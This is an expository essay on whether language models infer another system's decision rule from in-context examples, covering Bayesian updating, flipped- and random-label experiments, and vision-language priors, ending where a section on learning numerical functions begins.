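# Whether language models can build a working model of another system from examples in context

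## What has to be shown, with a worked case

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing. After training, its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, usually stay fixed, but its predictions still depend on the prompt. If the prompt lists a dozen English words with their French translations, then a thirteenth English word, the model will most likely continue in French. In-context learning is researchers' term for a change in a model's predictions caused by examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies the term to both learning from the usual handful of worked examples and learning a whole new language from the prompt.

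The examples can also come from the behaviour of another system, such as a spam filter, a mathematical function, a card player, a shopper or another AI. The model reads a log of what that system did and has to predict what it will do next. If it predicts well, it may have inferred from the log how that particular system works, or it may have relied on what it learned in training about similar systems and barely used the log.

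The target is the system whose behaviour the language model has to predict. The target's decision rule maps its situation, including its history where that matters, to what it does. A demonstration is one example in the prompt of a situation and what the target did in it. The language model's prior is how it predicts the target will behave when the prompt contains no demonstrations. A working model is an inferred decision rule good enough to predict the target in new situations, including those where the target's behaviour is unusual.

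### A refund agent with two possible rules

In an invented case, an online shop lets an AI agent decide on refund requests, and a language model gets the log. Under rule A, the agent approves a request if the item arrived damaged and otherwise refuses. Under rule B, it approves if the order cost less than 50 dollars and otherwise refuses. Most people would expect a refund agent to follow rule A, so A gets a prior probability of 0.99 and B gets 0.01. Whichever rule the agent has, it departs from it at random 5% of the time.

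Bayes' rule gives the revised probabilities:

p(rule | examples) ∝ p(examples | rule) × p(rule)

The probability of a rule given the examples is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of getting those examples if the rule is true. With only two rules, it is easiest to track the odds of B against A, which start at 1 to 99.

Suppose the log opens with eight requests. Some concern damaged goods costing 20 or 30 dollars, and the agent approves them all. The rest concern intact goods costing 80 dollars or more, and it refuses them all. Each decision has a probability of 0.95 under both A and B, so the ratio is 1 and the odds are still 1 to 99 after eight examples. More examples of the same kind would not change the odds.

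The ninth request is for an intact 30-dollar kettle, and the agent approves it. That has a probability of 0.95 under B and 0.05 under A, so the odds of B go up by a factor of 19. A demonstration like this one, on which the rival candidate rules give different answers, is a diagnostic example. (If the agent refused a refund on a damaged 200-dollar lamp, that would be another, and worth exactly as much.)

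| Diagnostic examples that fit B | Odds of B to A | Probability of B | Chance that the agent approves the next intact 30-dollar order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 99 | 1% | 6% |
| 1 | 19 : 99 | 16% | 19% |
| 2 | 361 : 99 | 78% | 76% |
| 3 | 6,859 : 99 | 99% | 94% |

The last column shows the average of the two rules' forecasts, weighted by each rule's current probability. After one odd approval, refusal is still more likely than approval for the next such order, but after two it no longer is.

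So the number of diagnostic examples matters, not the length of the log. A tester can put 200 demonstrations in a prompt and still supply no evidence on the point in dispute. Ding, Shao and colleagues (2025) prove a related formal result in *SkillGen*, which presents a method for choosing what to put in an agent's prompt. Under their assumptions, the informative part of a prompt is enough to identify the true task, and it separates that task from the alternatives at least as sharply as the whole prompt does.

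Accuracy can be misleading in such a case. Suppose the agent follows B, and the two rules disagree on 20 requests in every 100. A predictor that always applies A without using the log will still get about 77 right, while one that applies B will get 95. If the agent follows A instead, the same log-blind predictor will also get 95 right, because its prior was correct.

If rule B had started with a probability of one in ten thousand, three diagnostic examples would have raised it only to about 41%. A model that still forecasts by rule A after those examples may therefore be updating correctly from a very strong prior, and a single forecast isn't enough to distinguish this from a failure to learn. Tracking how the forecasts change as diagnostic examples come in is a better test.

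### Bayes' rule as a yardstick

None of this is a claim about how language models compute, though some researchers do make such a claim. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that a model infers a hidden concept common to the examples in its prompt, and supported this with experiments on a small synthetic dataset. Their mathematics concerns an ideal predictor and a particular family of artificial text sources. As *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out, it does not prove the result for arbitrary prompts in ordinary language.

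There is also evidence against it, at least for older models. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a property that any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data carries no information. If the model generates further observations and predicts again with them added to the prompt, its average prediction over many repetitions should not change, because it has received no new data. With Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the average did change in some settings, chiefly when the run of generated observations was long. All of these models are well out of date, so the result is better evidence against the general thesis than about any model in use now.

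Behaviour that looks Bayesian would not settle the question either. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, studied versions of Gemma-2 9B, a small open model, that recommend flights to a user with hidden preferences. A version trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant agreed with that assistant 84% of the time on new cases. A version trained on the users' true choices agreed with it 69% of the time, and the original model did little better than the one in three expected by chance. But many different beliefs about a user lead to the same recommendation, so even 84% agreement doesn't show which preferences the model attributed to the user.

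Bayes' rule is still useful as a standard of comparison. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) uses the term "Bayes gap" for the distance between a trained model and the best possible predictor given the same examples. The paper separates this gap from the uncertainty that would remain for any predictor after so few examples. Experimenters often make the comparison with a reference learner, a simple or optimal algorithm that gets the same examples as the language model.

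### What a finite record leaves open

The refund case had only two possible rules because its inventor allowed only two, but infinitely many rules fit a real log. Three diagnostic examples support "under 50 dollars", but they support "under 60 dollars" equally well if no order in the log fell between 50 and 60 dollars, and "under 50 dollars except on Sundays" if the log has no Sunday in it. More data will remove some of these candidates but never all of them, because a finite log leaves out most of the situations the target could meet. A learner can choose among the candidates that fit equally well only by using its prior. Having a prior is therefore not a defect, since nothing could learn a rule from examples without one.

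The rivals can be quite ordinary. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, had language models identify and then imitate rock-paper-scissors players whose strategies the experimenters knew. A player who picks moves at random in fixed proportions and one who reacts to what just happened can both play rock, paper and scissors about equally often. In 41.8% of the 282 cases where a model got the strategy wrong, the proportions of moves were still within 0.02 of the true ones, so comparing only the proportions would have missed the error.

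Inferring a target's preferences is harder still. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) assume an observer knows what an agent does in every situation. They then split the agent into a reward function, which scores outcomes, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. For any reward function, there is a planner that yields the observed behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output that behaviour.

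The paper's main argument is that preferring simple explanations does not help. Absurd pairs like the one just given are among the simplest that fit. Every sensible pair also has a counterpart of about the same complexity, with the reward function negated and the planner reversed. For example, an agent that competently saves the shop money behaves exactly like one that wants to lose money but always picks the actions that serve that aim least. People rule out the second description automatically, using assumptions about agents that do not come from the behaviour itself. For this reason, a working model, as defined above, has to get the target's behaviour right but need not identify its aims.

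### Four demands of increasing strength

The weakest requirement is that the model can predict the target's next action. In the refund case, either rule predicts it correctly whenever the next request is for a refund on a cheap damaged item.

A stricter test requires correct predictions in situations unlike those in the demonstrations. *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) requires this of systems that recommend things to people, which must be tested on new decision problems and judged against the optimal choice for that particular person. This test rules out copying from the log but not a lucky prior, since a model that has always assumed rule A will predict a rule-A agent well even for products and prices it has never seen.

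To rule out the possibility that the model is only relying on its prior, a test must require it to predict the target's behavior where that behavior departs from expectation. For example, after the agent approves the intact kettle, the model must predict that the agent will approve the intact toaster, even though the model's prior favors the opposite answer. The test needs a target with an unusual rule, examples in the prompt that distinguish this rule from the expected one, and test cases where the expected rule gives the wrong answer.

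Last, a model might state the target's rule in words or code, or execute it by producing the target's decisions over a long stretch. This is usually harder than forecasting one action, though the order of difficulty isn't strict. Wang and colleagues found that a model sometimes followed a player's rule but couldn't name the player.

Someone who oversees an AI system by using another model to forecast its behavior mostly wants warning of the cases where the system will not do what everybody assumes. A forecaster with only a good prior would give the same reassuring forecast for a sound system and a faulty one. Theory of mind, the psychologists' term for the ability to infer what others believe and want, is similarly useful mainly when somebody acts on a mistaken belief or an unusual wish. In other cases, the facts of the situation and a general idea of how people behave are enough to predict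 what someone will do. Acting well on a forecast is a separate ability, which Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call functional theory of mind to distinguish it from prediction alone.

### Evidence from behaviour and evidence from stories

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes ToMnet, an early attempt to get a machine to build such models from behaviour alone. ToMnet is a neural network, though not a language model, trained on the behaviour of software agents in small grid mazes to predict what each would do next. One part of the network condenses an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers that summarises its character. Another part does the same for the current episode, and a third combines both summaries with the present state of the maze to make the prediction. The paper describes the weights as the prior, since they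 hold what the agents in training had in common, while the character summary holds what is specific to this agent.

ToMnet predicted behavior well within its small world. For agents that moved at random, each with its own fixed preferences among the moves, its forecasts were close to Bayes-optimal. For agents that went after one of four objects, one past episode could be enough. If an agent had gone out of its way to reach a distant object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek out that object again from anywhere in a new maze. ToMnet mostly predicted that an agent that had taken the nearest object would again take whichever object was nearest.

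Rabinowitz and colleagues also built a maze version of the Sally-Anne test, which checks whether a child understands that someone else can hold a false belief. As Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) tell the story in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Sally leaves a sandwich on the table and goes out, Anne puts it under the couch, and the child has to say where Sally will look. In the maze, an agent saw its favourite object but had to walk to another spot before going to it, and could see only two squares in any direction. Sometimes the objects changed places while the agent couldn't see them. ToMnet was given the whole maze, but still predicted that the agent would head for the old location. A ToMnet trained without such swaps showed the same pattern, though the network somewhat overestimated how much changes out of sight would affect the agent.

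The choice of test agents limits what these results show. In the experiments with agents that had learned to navigate, the researchers trained ToMnet on 120 agents and tested it on 120 others, but the new ones came from the same three designs and had the same four possible favourites. In the experiments with random agents, they also trained the network on one kind and tested it on another, and its forecasts got worse. ToMnet could tell individuals apart within the range its training had covered, but the experiments don't establish how well it would forecast the behaviour of an agent outside that range.

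Research on language models has relied much more on stories. Hu and colleagues note that GPT-4 solved 75% of one set of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do, and the leading models now have little trouble with short Sally-Anne stories. Models have done worse on altered stories. In one standard story, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and the model is asked what a character who has only read the label believes is inside. The psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn, and models of the time still answered incorrectly. But failures are also hard to interpret. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports an analysis that attributes many such errors to poor knowledge of the physical world, since a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag.

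Longer stories add difficulties that have little to do with reasoning about minds. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o translate each story into a formal language. An ordinary program then tracked where everything was and who had seen or heard what, and passed the result back to the model. The model's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 88.3% on one benchmark, where people score 82.5%, and from 41.8% to 88.8% on another, where people score 93.5%. Most of what had looked like weak reasoning about beliefs was a failure to keep track of these details. But of 40 remaining errors that the team examined, 27 were mistakes about beliefs or hypothetical situations.

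A model that answers correctly may still be relying on something more general than an understanding of other minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) searched Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, for the components that respond when Sally's belief no longer matches the world. Largely the same components respond when a photograph is out of date, or when a Python program changes a list after copying it. The researchers then added the internal signal for an outdated photograph while the model was answering questions about beliefs. This pushed the answers towards the alternative location at least as strongly as the signal from belief stories did. The researchers leave open whether the model also has some mechanisms specific to beliefs.

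A simpler problem with using these stories to test for working models is that they contain no demonstrations. The reader learns nothing about Sally in particular. Anyone in her place would look on the table, so a reader who keeps track of events and has a sound general idea of people will answer correctly. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) therefore turns to opponents whose beliefs the experimenter can compute at every move. But changing the labels in a familiar classification task is enough to test whether examples can overrule a prior, without an opponent or any other mind.

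## Change the labels in the examples

Language models can tell a positive film review from a negative one without examples, because their training text contains a great many reviews. An experimenter can put labelled reviews in the prompt, change the labels, and check whether the model's answers on new reviews change. The target is then whoever supposedly labelled the reviews. A review with a changed label is a diagnostic example, because the ordinary rule and the labeller's rule give it different labels.

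Experimenters change the labels in three main ways. With random labels, a coin toss decides whether each review in the prompt is labeled "positive" or "negative". With flipped labels, every positive review is labeled "negative" and vice versa. With meaningless labels, "foo" consistently replaces one of the two words and "bar" the other.

The results are easier to interpret by comparison with two hypothetical models. One uses only its prior and classifies 90% of new reviews correctly. The other has no prior about reviews and learns the whole mapping from the demonstrations, and it also gets 90% right when their labels are correct.

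| Labels in the prompt | Model that uses only its prior | Model that uses only the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 90% |
| Random | 90% | 50% |
| Flipped | 90% | 10% |
| Meaningless (scored against the new symbols) | 50% | 90% |

Whether the labels are correct, random or flipped, an answer is scored as right if it matches the true label. With flipped labels, a low score is therefore a sign that the model has learned to copy the labeller's reversal. Some researchers score against the flipped labels instead, so a high score is the sign of learning. Correct labels can't distinguish between the two models.

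Random labels are a weaker test than flipped labels of whether a model learns from its examples. A learner might consider only two possibilities, the ordinary mapping and its reverse. About half of the random labels support each, so the evidence cancels out and the learner stays with the ordinary mapping. It still scores 90%, even though it took every example into account. Only a learner that also considers the possibility that the labels are random should lose confidence. Flipped labels all support the reverse mapping, so the evidence doesn't cancel out.

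### The finding that labels barely matter

The dispute began with *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), which tested six language models on classification and multiple-choice questions from 26 datasets. The models ranged from GPT-2 Large, with 774 million weights, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. The two largest were tested on only six of the datasets because of cost. Each prompt normally held 16 examples. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. The models still scored much higher with randomly labeled examples than with no examples.

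The team then tested what the examples contributed. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label directly. The models seemed to use the examples mainly to learn what kind of text to expect and which answers to choose from, and to rely on their training to match answers to texts.

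Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. On a task with two labels, this means swapping them. MetaICL, a small model with extra training in learning from examples, kept 92% of the benefit of the examples on classification and 100% on multiple choice. GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, kept 97% on multiple choice but lost nearly 10 points on classification.

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) studied the same question with 17 classification datasets and found a much larger effect. It fitted a straight line to accuracy against the percentage of correct labels in the prompt. In its set-up the average slope was 0.309, so changing all the labels from correct to wrong would lower accuracy by about 31 points. Of the imaginary models in the table, the one that uses only its prior would have a slope of 0, and the one that uses only the examples would have a slope of 0.8.

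Results varied widely around this average. On some datasets accuracy rose slightly as the labels got worse, while on a hate speech dataset the slope was 0.815, and GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels. A model with no prior would show such large drops, but they may instead come from simple copying. If one label is much more common than the other, flipping every label also changes which one is common in the prompt, so a model that repeats the most common label will go from mostly right to mostly wrong. Accuracy rewards this copying, whereas Min and colleagues scored classification with macro-F1, which gives rare and common labels equal weight.

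At the other extreme, the models did badly even with correct labels on most of the datasets with slopes below 0.1. A model that can't do a task has little accuracy to lose, so including such tasks makes labels look unimportant.

Models were also less sensitive to wrong labels under the "channel" method of getting an answer. This method measures how probable the model finds the review given each label, while the usual method measures how probable it finds each label given the review. Min and colleagues used both.

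A small drop in accuracy can be a large share of what the examples contributed. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* proposes dividing the loss from random labels by the gain from correctly labeled examples. If a model scores 60% with no examples, 80% with correct labels and 75% with random ones, random labels lose 5 of the 20 points gained, or a quarter.

### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) proposed in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* that both sides were partly right, because examples can help in two ways. Task recognition means using the examples only to identify a familiar task, then answering from prior knowledge. If a model does only this, shuffling the labels among the examples would not change its answer, because its answer depends only on the set of inputs and the set of labels. Task learning means learning the mapping from inputs to labels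 from the examples, so the way they are paired matters.

Pan and colleagues used random labels to measure recognition and meaningless ones to measure learning. They also removed the instructions from the prompts with meaningless labels, so that nothing named the task. Models can have prior associations even with symbols (these models associated "0" with negative), so the researchers drew a new assignment of symbols to labels for every prompt.

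The experiments covered GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models of various sizes on 16 datasets. When the labels in the examples were random, scores hardly changed with model size or the number of examples. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, scored about 10 points above chance with eight examples. When meaningless symbols replaced the labels, small models scored poorly, but scores rose steeply with both model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with the symbols as with the ordinary labels. Scores rose less steeply on harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

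This explains much of what Min and colleagues saw. Most of their models had 13 billion weights or fewer, and their prompts were short. Under those conditions, performance comes mostly from recognition.

When the labels in the examples are flipped, recognizing the task and learning from the examples lead to opposite answers. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples of each label and flipped the labels on a growing share of them. Averaged over six two-label tasks, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all of them flipped. Reversing every answer would have taken it to 9.7%, so it fell about five-sixths of the way. Small models stayed near or above chance, and the original GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, fell to chance but no lower.

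As the models grew, their ability to learn from the examples evidently increased faster than the strength of their priors. The team had thought larger models might do worse, since they presumably have stronger priors to overcome. Results with meaningless labels also suggest that larger models learn better from the examples. When deciding whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM was near chance with 8 billion and 62 billion weights, but well above it with 540 billion.

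Wei and colleagues also compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, the same model after further training on tasks phrased as instructions (instruction tuning). Flan-PaLM was better at learning the labels "foo" and "bar", and its 8-billion-parameter version beat the untuned version by 9.6 points. But it was worse at following flipped labels. When every label in the examples was flipped, the best PaLM model's accuracy on the original labels fell to 31%, while no Flan-PaLM model fell clearly below chance. Instruction tuning apparently strengthened the models' reliance on the usual meanings of words like "positive" more than their learning of new mappings.

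That may not hold for all instruction-tuned models, because text-davinci-002, which belongs to OpenAI's instruction-following InstructGPT family, gave the most striking reversal in the study. Wei and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had the same base model as GPT-3, so they didn't compare the two to isolate the effect of tuning.

### What accuracy leaves out

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) tested random labels again in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, using log likelihood, a more sensitive measure than accuracy. Log likelihood is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right label, while accuracy depends only on which label the model ranks highest. If the probability of the right label drops from 95% to 60%, accuracy stays the same but log likelihood drops from −0.05 to −0.51.

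Kossen and colleagues tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models with every number of examples from zero to the most that fit in the prompt. For LLaMA-2-70B, the most capable of them, random labels reduced the log likelihood of the right label on all nine tasks. The reduction on film reviews was 0.51, which lowers the typical probability of the right label by about 40%. The Falcon models' predictions also became less certain as randomly labelled examples were added, as they should if the labels seem to be guesses. This happened even where accuracy barely changed.

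They give four reasons for reaching a different conclusion from Min and colleagues:

- The earlier study did not look at probabilities, which react more to random labels than accuracy does.
- It used 16 examples, while the damage from random labels grows with longer prompts.
- Only one of its models, GPT-3, had more than 20 billion weights, and larger models react more.
- On some of its tasks the models may have been close to guessing, so wrong labels could do little harm.

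The point about 16 examples is slightly unfair, because Min and colleagues varied the number of examples in a follow-up test. The loss from random labels mostly stayed between 0.8 and 1.6 points. But the test used only MetaICL and GPT-J, which have at most 6 billion weights each, so it doesn't show what happens in large models.

Kossen and colleagues used private messages between two of the paper's authors to test whether a model could learn a task that was certainly not in its training data. The model was given messages labelled with the sender's name and had to identify who wrote the next one. Every model except the smaller instruction-tuned Falcon beat chance, and larger LLaMA-2 models did better than smaller ones. Training may well have taught a model how people's writing differs in general, but it could not have taught it which habits belonged to which of these two people. Among the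 label studies, this task comes closest to learning a particular target.

When the labels were flipped, the models' accuracy against the new labels rose well above chance. But the models remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and the gap had stopped shrinking by the time the prompt was full. Telling the models about the flip in the instructions helped at first but did not close the gap. Arbitrary labels such as A and B were easier to learn than flipped labels and harder than ordinary ones, and it made no difference which letter stood for positive. Kossen and colleagues concluded that examples cannot fully overcome what a model learned about labels in training.

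This result seems to contradict Wei and colleagues mostly because the two teams set different standards. Wei and colleagues count a model as having overruled its prior when its answers follow the flipped labels clearly more often than not. Kossen and colleagues want the model to become as sure of the flipped labels as of the ordinary ones, given enough examples. The lower standard will often be enough for someone who needs to predict the labeller's next decision, but not for someone who needs to know how far to trust the prediction. The number of examples was also tightly limited in 2023, when prompts could hold much less text than they can now.

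Kossen and colleagues also changed the labels partway through the prompt. One version switched from ordinary labels to flipped ones, another switched from flipped to ordinary, and a third alternated between them after every example. A learner that weighs all examples equally should make the same predictions in all three versions once it has seen equal numbers of each kind. The models instead leaned towards the most recent labelling.

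The researchers count this as a departure from conventional learning, which is right if the labeller follows a fixed rule. But real systems can change, and recent behaviour is the best guide to an updated spam filter or a player who has switched tactics. The experiment doesn't show whether the models were sensibly allowing for change or just giving extra weight to nearby text.

### How many examples it takes

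If a model's prior can give way, one would like to know when. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* offers a formula. It treats the model as dividing its belief between its default behaviour and the behaviour in the examples. After N examples, the odds in favour of the new behaviour are given by

log odds = b + γ × N^(1 − α)

Here b is the log of the prior odds, which is negative when the examples go against expectation. The number γ measures how much evidence an example carries, and α, between 0 and 1, makes each further example count for less. With α at 0, every example counts in full, as Bayes' rule requires for independent evidence. The model switches when the log odds reach zero, which happens at

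N* = (−b / γ)^(1 / (1 − α))

An invented case shows how much α matters. Suppose the prior odds of a flipped labeller are 1 to 99, and each example is nine times as probable if the labeller flips. Flipping becomes more likely than not after 3 examples if α is 0, and after 5 if α is 0.5. If the prior odds are one in a million, it takes 7 examples with α at 0 and 40 with α at 0.5. So when a model needs dozens of examples to follow flipped labels, it may have a very strong prior against flipping, it may be discounting repeated evidence, or both.

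The researchers fitted the formula mainly to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, using up to 128 examples. In most of the tests, the examples showed someone answering questions as a psychopath or a narcissist would. As the number of examples grew, the share of answers in character rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off. The correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was 0.98. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B took on the characters after only a few examples.

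They also tried financial news with its three sentiment labels swapped around. The model learned the swapped labels, but it needed substantially more examples than it did to take on a character. The formula again fitted well (a correlation of 0.96). The researchers calculated these correlations on data they had held back from the fitting, but that data differed from the rest only in how strongly they had pushed the model's internal activations towards one behaviour or the other. They had to observe the model on a task before they could predict when it would switch, so nobody can yet use the formula to predict how many examples a new task will need.

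An S-shaped curve makes experiments with few examples hard to interpret, since they may stop just before the steep part. This difficulty applies to *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025), which tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights on eight tasks, using at most eight examples. The paper concludes that such models cannot learn flipped labels. Its main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model on every task.

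That zero follows from the definition. The rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label. When every label changes, the two always differ, so no answer can match both. A model would score zero whether it had learned the reversal perfectly or ignored the examples.

One informative figure in the paper is how often the answers agree with the flipped labels. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with eight examples, it was 52.6% on SST-2, a standard set of sentences from film reviews, and 51.6% on a set of longer reviews. On tasks with two labels, this figure and the accuracy against true labels add up to 100%, so the other models' agreement can be calculated by subtracting the accuracies Krishna Kumar published from 100%.

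| Agreement with flipped labels on SST-2 | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 21.5% | 16.6% | 33.6% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13.4% | 23.6% | 31.4% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7% | 21.7% | 35.3% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 15.0% | 27.0% | 37.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 13.0% | 12.1% | 15.2% | 18.4% |

The rate at which these models followed the flipped labels hadn't levelled off for any of them at eight examples, and for most it was rising fast. The base version of Llama already followed the flipped labels more often than the true ones. It also followed them more than the instruction-tuned version did, as Wei and colleagues would have predicted from PaLM, both on this task and on three of the other four two-label tasks. Within this size range, larger models didn't consistently follow the flipped labels more. Gemma-3-12B followed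 them more than Gemma-3-4B but less than the smaller Llama and Qwen models.

An average of 52% could mean that the model guessed on every review, or that it reversed all its answers after some sets of examples and none after others. Tasks with more labels are more informative. On news topics, Krishna Kumar rotated the four labels by one place. With eight examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the true label 43.9% of the time and the shifted label 20.8%, so about a third of its answers were neither. The examples had weakened the old mapping but had not replaced it with the new one. His description of these answers as incoherent seems right, although eight examples provide only about two for each topic.

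The prompts also make the results harder to interpret, because each began with an instruction to act as a sentiment classifier and classify the sentiment of the review. When the example labels were flipped, the instruction and the examples called for opposite answers. A model that gave the true sentiment was following the instruction, and may still have learned what the labeller did. A fairer test of whether the model had learned the labeller's behaviour would be to tell the model that somebody else labelled the reviews and ask what that person would write next.

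Other recent studies find some learning even in small models. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, tested models of about 1 to 1.5 billion weights, including some that don't use the transformer, the design behind most language models. Performance varied a good deal with the share of correct labels, contrary to what Min and colleagues had found, and all the models did better on flipped labels with examples than without. But a model with a good prior starts well below chance when scored on flipped labels, so it can improve a lot and still be wrong most of the time. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) also describes cases where the labels in the examples override what the words mean.

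*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a harder task, a puzzle in which the model must say whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "yes" and "no" reversed. The model did very badly when it learned only from examples in the prompt, and much better after training that changed its weights. The model has to trace the route and then reverse its conclusion, so a mistake in either step makes it look as if it had kept the usual meanings of "yes" and "no".

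These experiments don't cover the most capable models. The largest model Krishna Kumar tested has 12 billion weights, and *Belief Dynamics* tested swapped financial labels on a model with 8 billion. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model could write that the labels look reversed and then reverse its own. Given the trend with size, the best current models would probably follow flipped labels after a handful of examples, but that is an extrapolation, and the failures of small models are poor evidence about them.

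### Separate components for recognition and learning

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the two abilities in the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier positions in the prompt to the current one. They classed a head as a recognition head if its output pointed strongly towards the possible labels as a group, and as a learning head if its output favoured the correct label over the others. Most of the published results are for Llama-3-8B with eight examples in the prompt.

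Normally, nearly all of the model's answers were labels from the prompt. Switching off the top 3% of recognition heads reduced that share to about 20%. When the top 3% of learning heads were switched off instead, most answers were still labels from the prompt, but accuracy fell by about 30%.

The researchers then changed the prompt to disable each ability. Scrambling the letters of the example texts left no mapping to learn, and switching off the learning heads then made almost no further difference. Replacing the labels with arbitrary symbols made the original recognition heads much less important, while the learning heads mattered as much as before.

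These results support the idea of two separable processes, but the two groups define recognition slightly differently. For Pan and colleagues, it included answering from prior knowledge once the task was clear. Yang and colleagues use the term only for identifying the set of labels. Their learning heads help to pick the right label, but with ordinary labels, prior knowledge also favours the right one. These heads attend mostly to the new review rather than to the examples, so part of their effect may come from prior knowledge. The experiment with arbitrary symbols is better evidence that they also help with mappings that come from the prompt.

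### Pictures that contradict expectations

The most recent evidence comes from models that take images as well as text. When shown a peacock edited to have three legs and asked how many are visible, these models often answer two. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the models fail to detect the third leg, or detect it but answer from what they learned about birds in training. They edited pictures for five tasks, such as counting legs, naming an animal's colour and identifying a traffic sign's shape, and also used unedited pictures in which the usual answer is correct. The examples in the prompt included both kinds where possible, with a balanced set of answers, so a model could not succeed by always giving an unusual answer.

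With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 235B, the largest model in the study, gained 27.2 points on the edited pictures and 2.9 on the unedited ones. The version with 32 billion weights gained 15.1 points on the edited pictures and lost 1.6 on the unedited ones. If the examples had taught only the answer format, accuracy should have risen about equally on both kinds of picture. The versions with 4 and 8 billion weights gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on the edited pictures. Across five model families, at sizes of around 30 billion weights, overall accuracy rose by 9.7 to 30.3 points.

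The researchers also identified the parts of the image representation that encoded the familiar object, such as "peacock", and blocked them while the model answered. Even without examples, this raised Gemma-4 31B's counting score from 40.9% to 58.8%, so recognising the animal had been causing some of the errors.

So examples can override a strong prior in fairly recent models, and by a wide margin. But they did so by getting the model to use an ability it already had, and they helped little where that ability was weak. The gains shrank for animals with four or five legs. On plain drawings of 8 to 16 shapes, where no knowledge of animals could interfere, examples improved the answers for some numbers and worsened them for others, including 10 and 15.

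### A relabelled category is not a new rule

The same limitation applies to the text experiments. A model that follows flipped sentiment labels still uses its own understanding of which reviews are positive. It only has to learn from the examples which label goes with which sentiment, and there are two possibilities. Using "foo" and "bar" as the labels also leaves two. Four news topics allow 24 arrangements, far fewer than the number of rules that a real target, such as the refund agent, might follow.

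Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model that learns new symbols in their experiments may be matching the examples to a concept from its training, which they say could count as an advanced form of task recognition. The test by Kossen and colleagues on their private messages goes further, because the model had to learn from the examples how to tell two people's messages apart as well as which label to give each person. But a model might beat chance on this test just by noticing that one person writes longer messages.

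Flipping every label also makes the labeller's oddity obvious, since each example contradicts the ordinary rule. Real systems more often behave normally in most cases and oddly in a few. A content filter might work as expected except that it lets through anything containing a link to one particular site. A log of its decisions could contain hundreds of ordinary cases and only two or three that show this exception. A model that reverses its answers after seeing 32 flipped reviews might still miss the exception, or apply it to cases where it doesn't belong.

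To test whether a model can learn the boundary between categories from the examples, an experimenter needs inputs that its training has not already taught it to categorize. Numbers are the easiest such inputs to produce.

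## Give it a numerical function to learn

An experimenter can also fill a prompt with pairs of numbers, each an input x and the output y of a target function, and then ask for the output at a new x. A language model's prior helps little here, because training taught it what a positive review looks like but not the value of an arbitrary function at 4.7. If the experimenter draws the functions from a known probability distribution, they can also calculate the best possible prediction after any number of examples and use a learner that makes those predictions as a reference.

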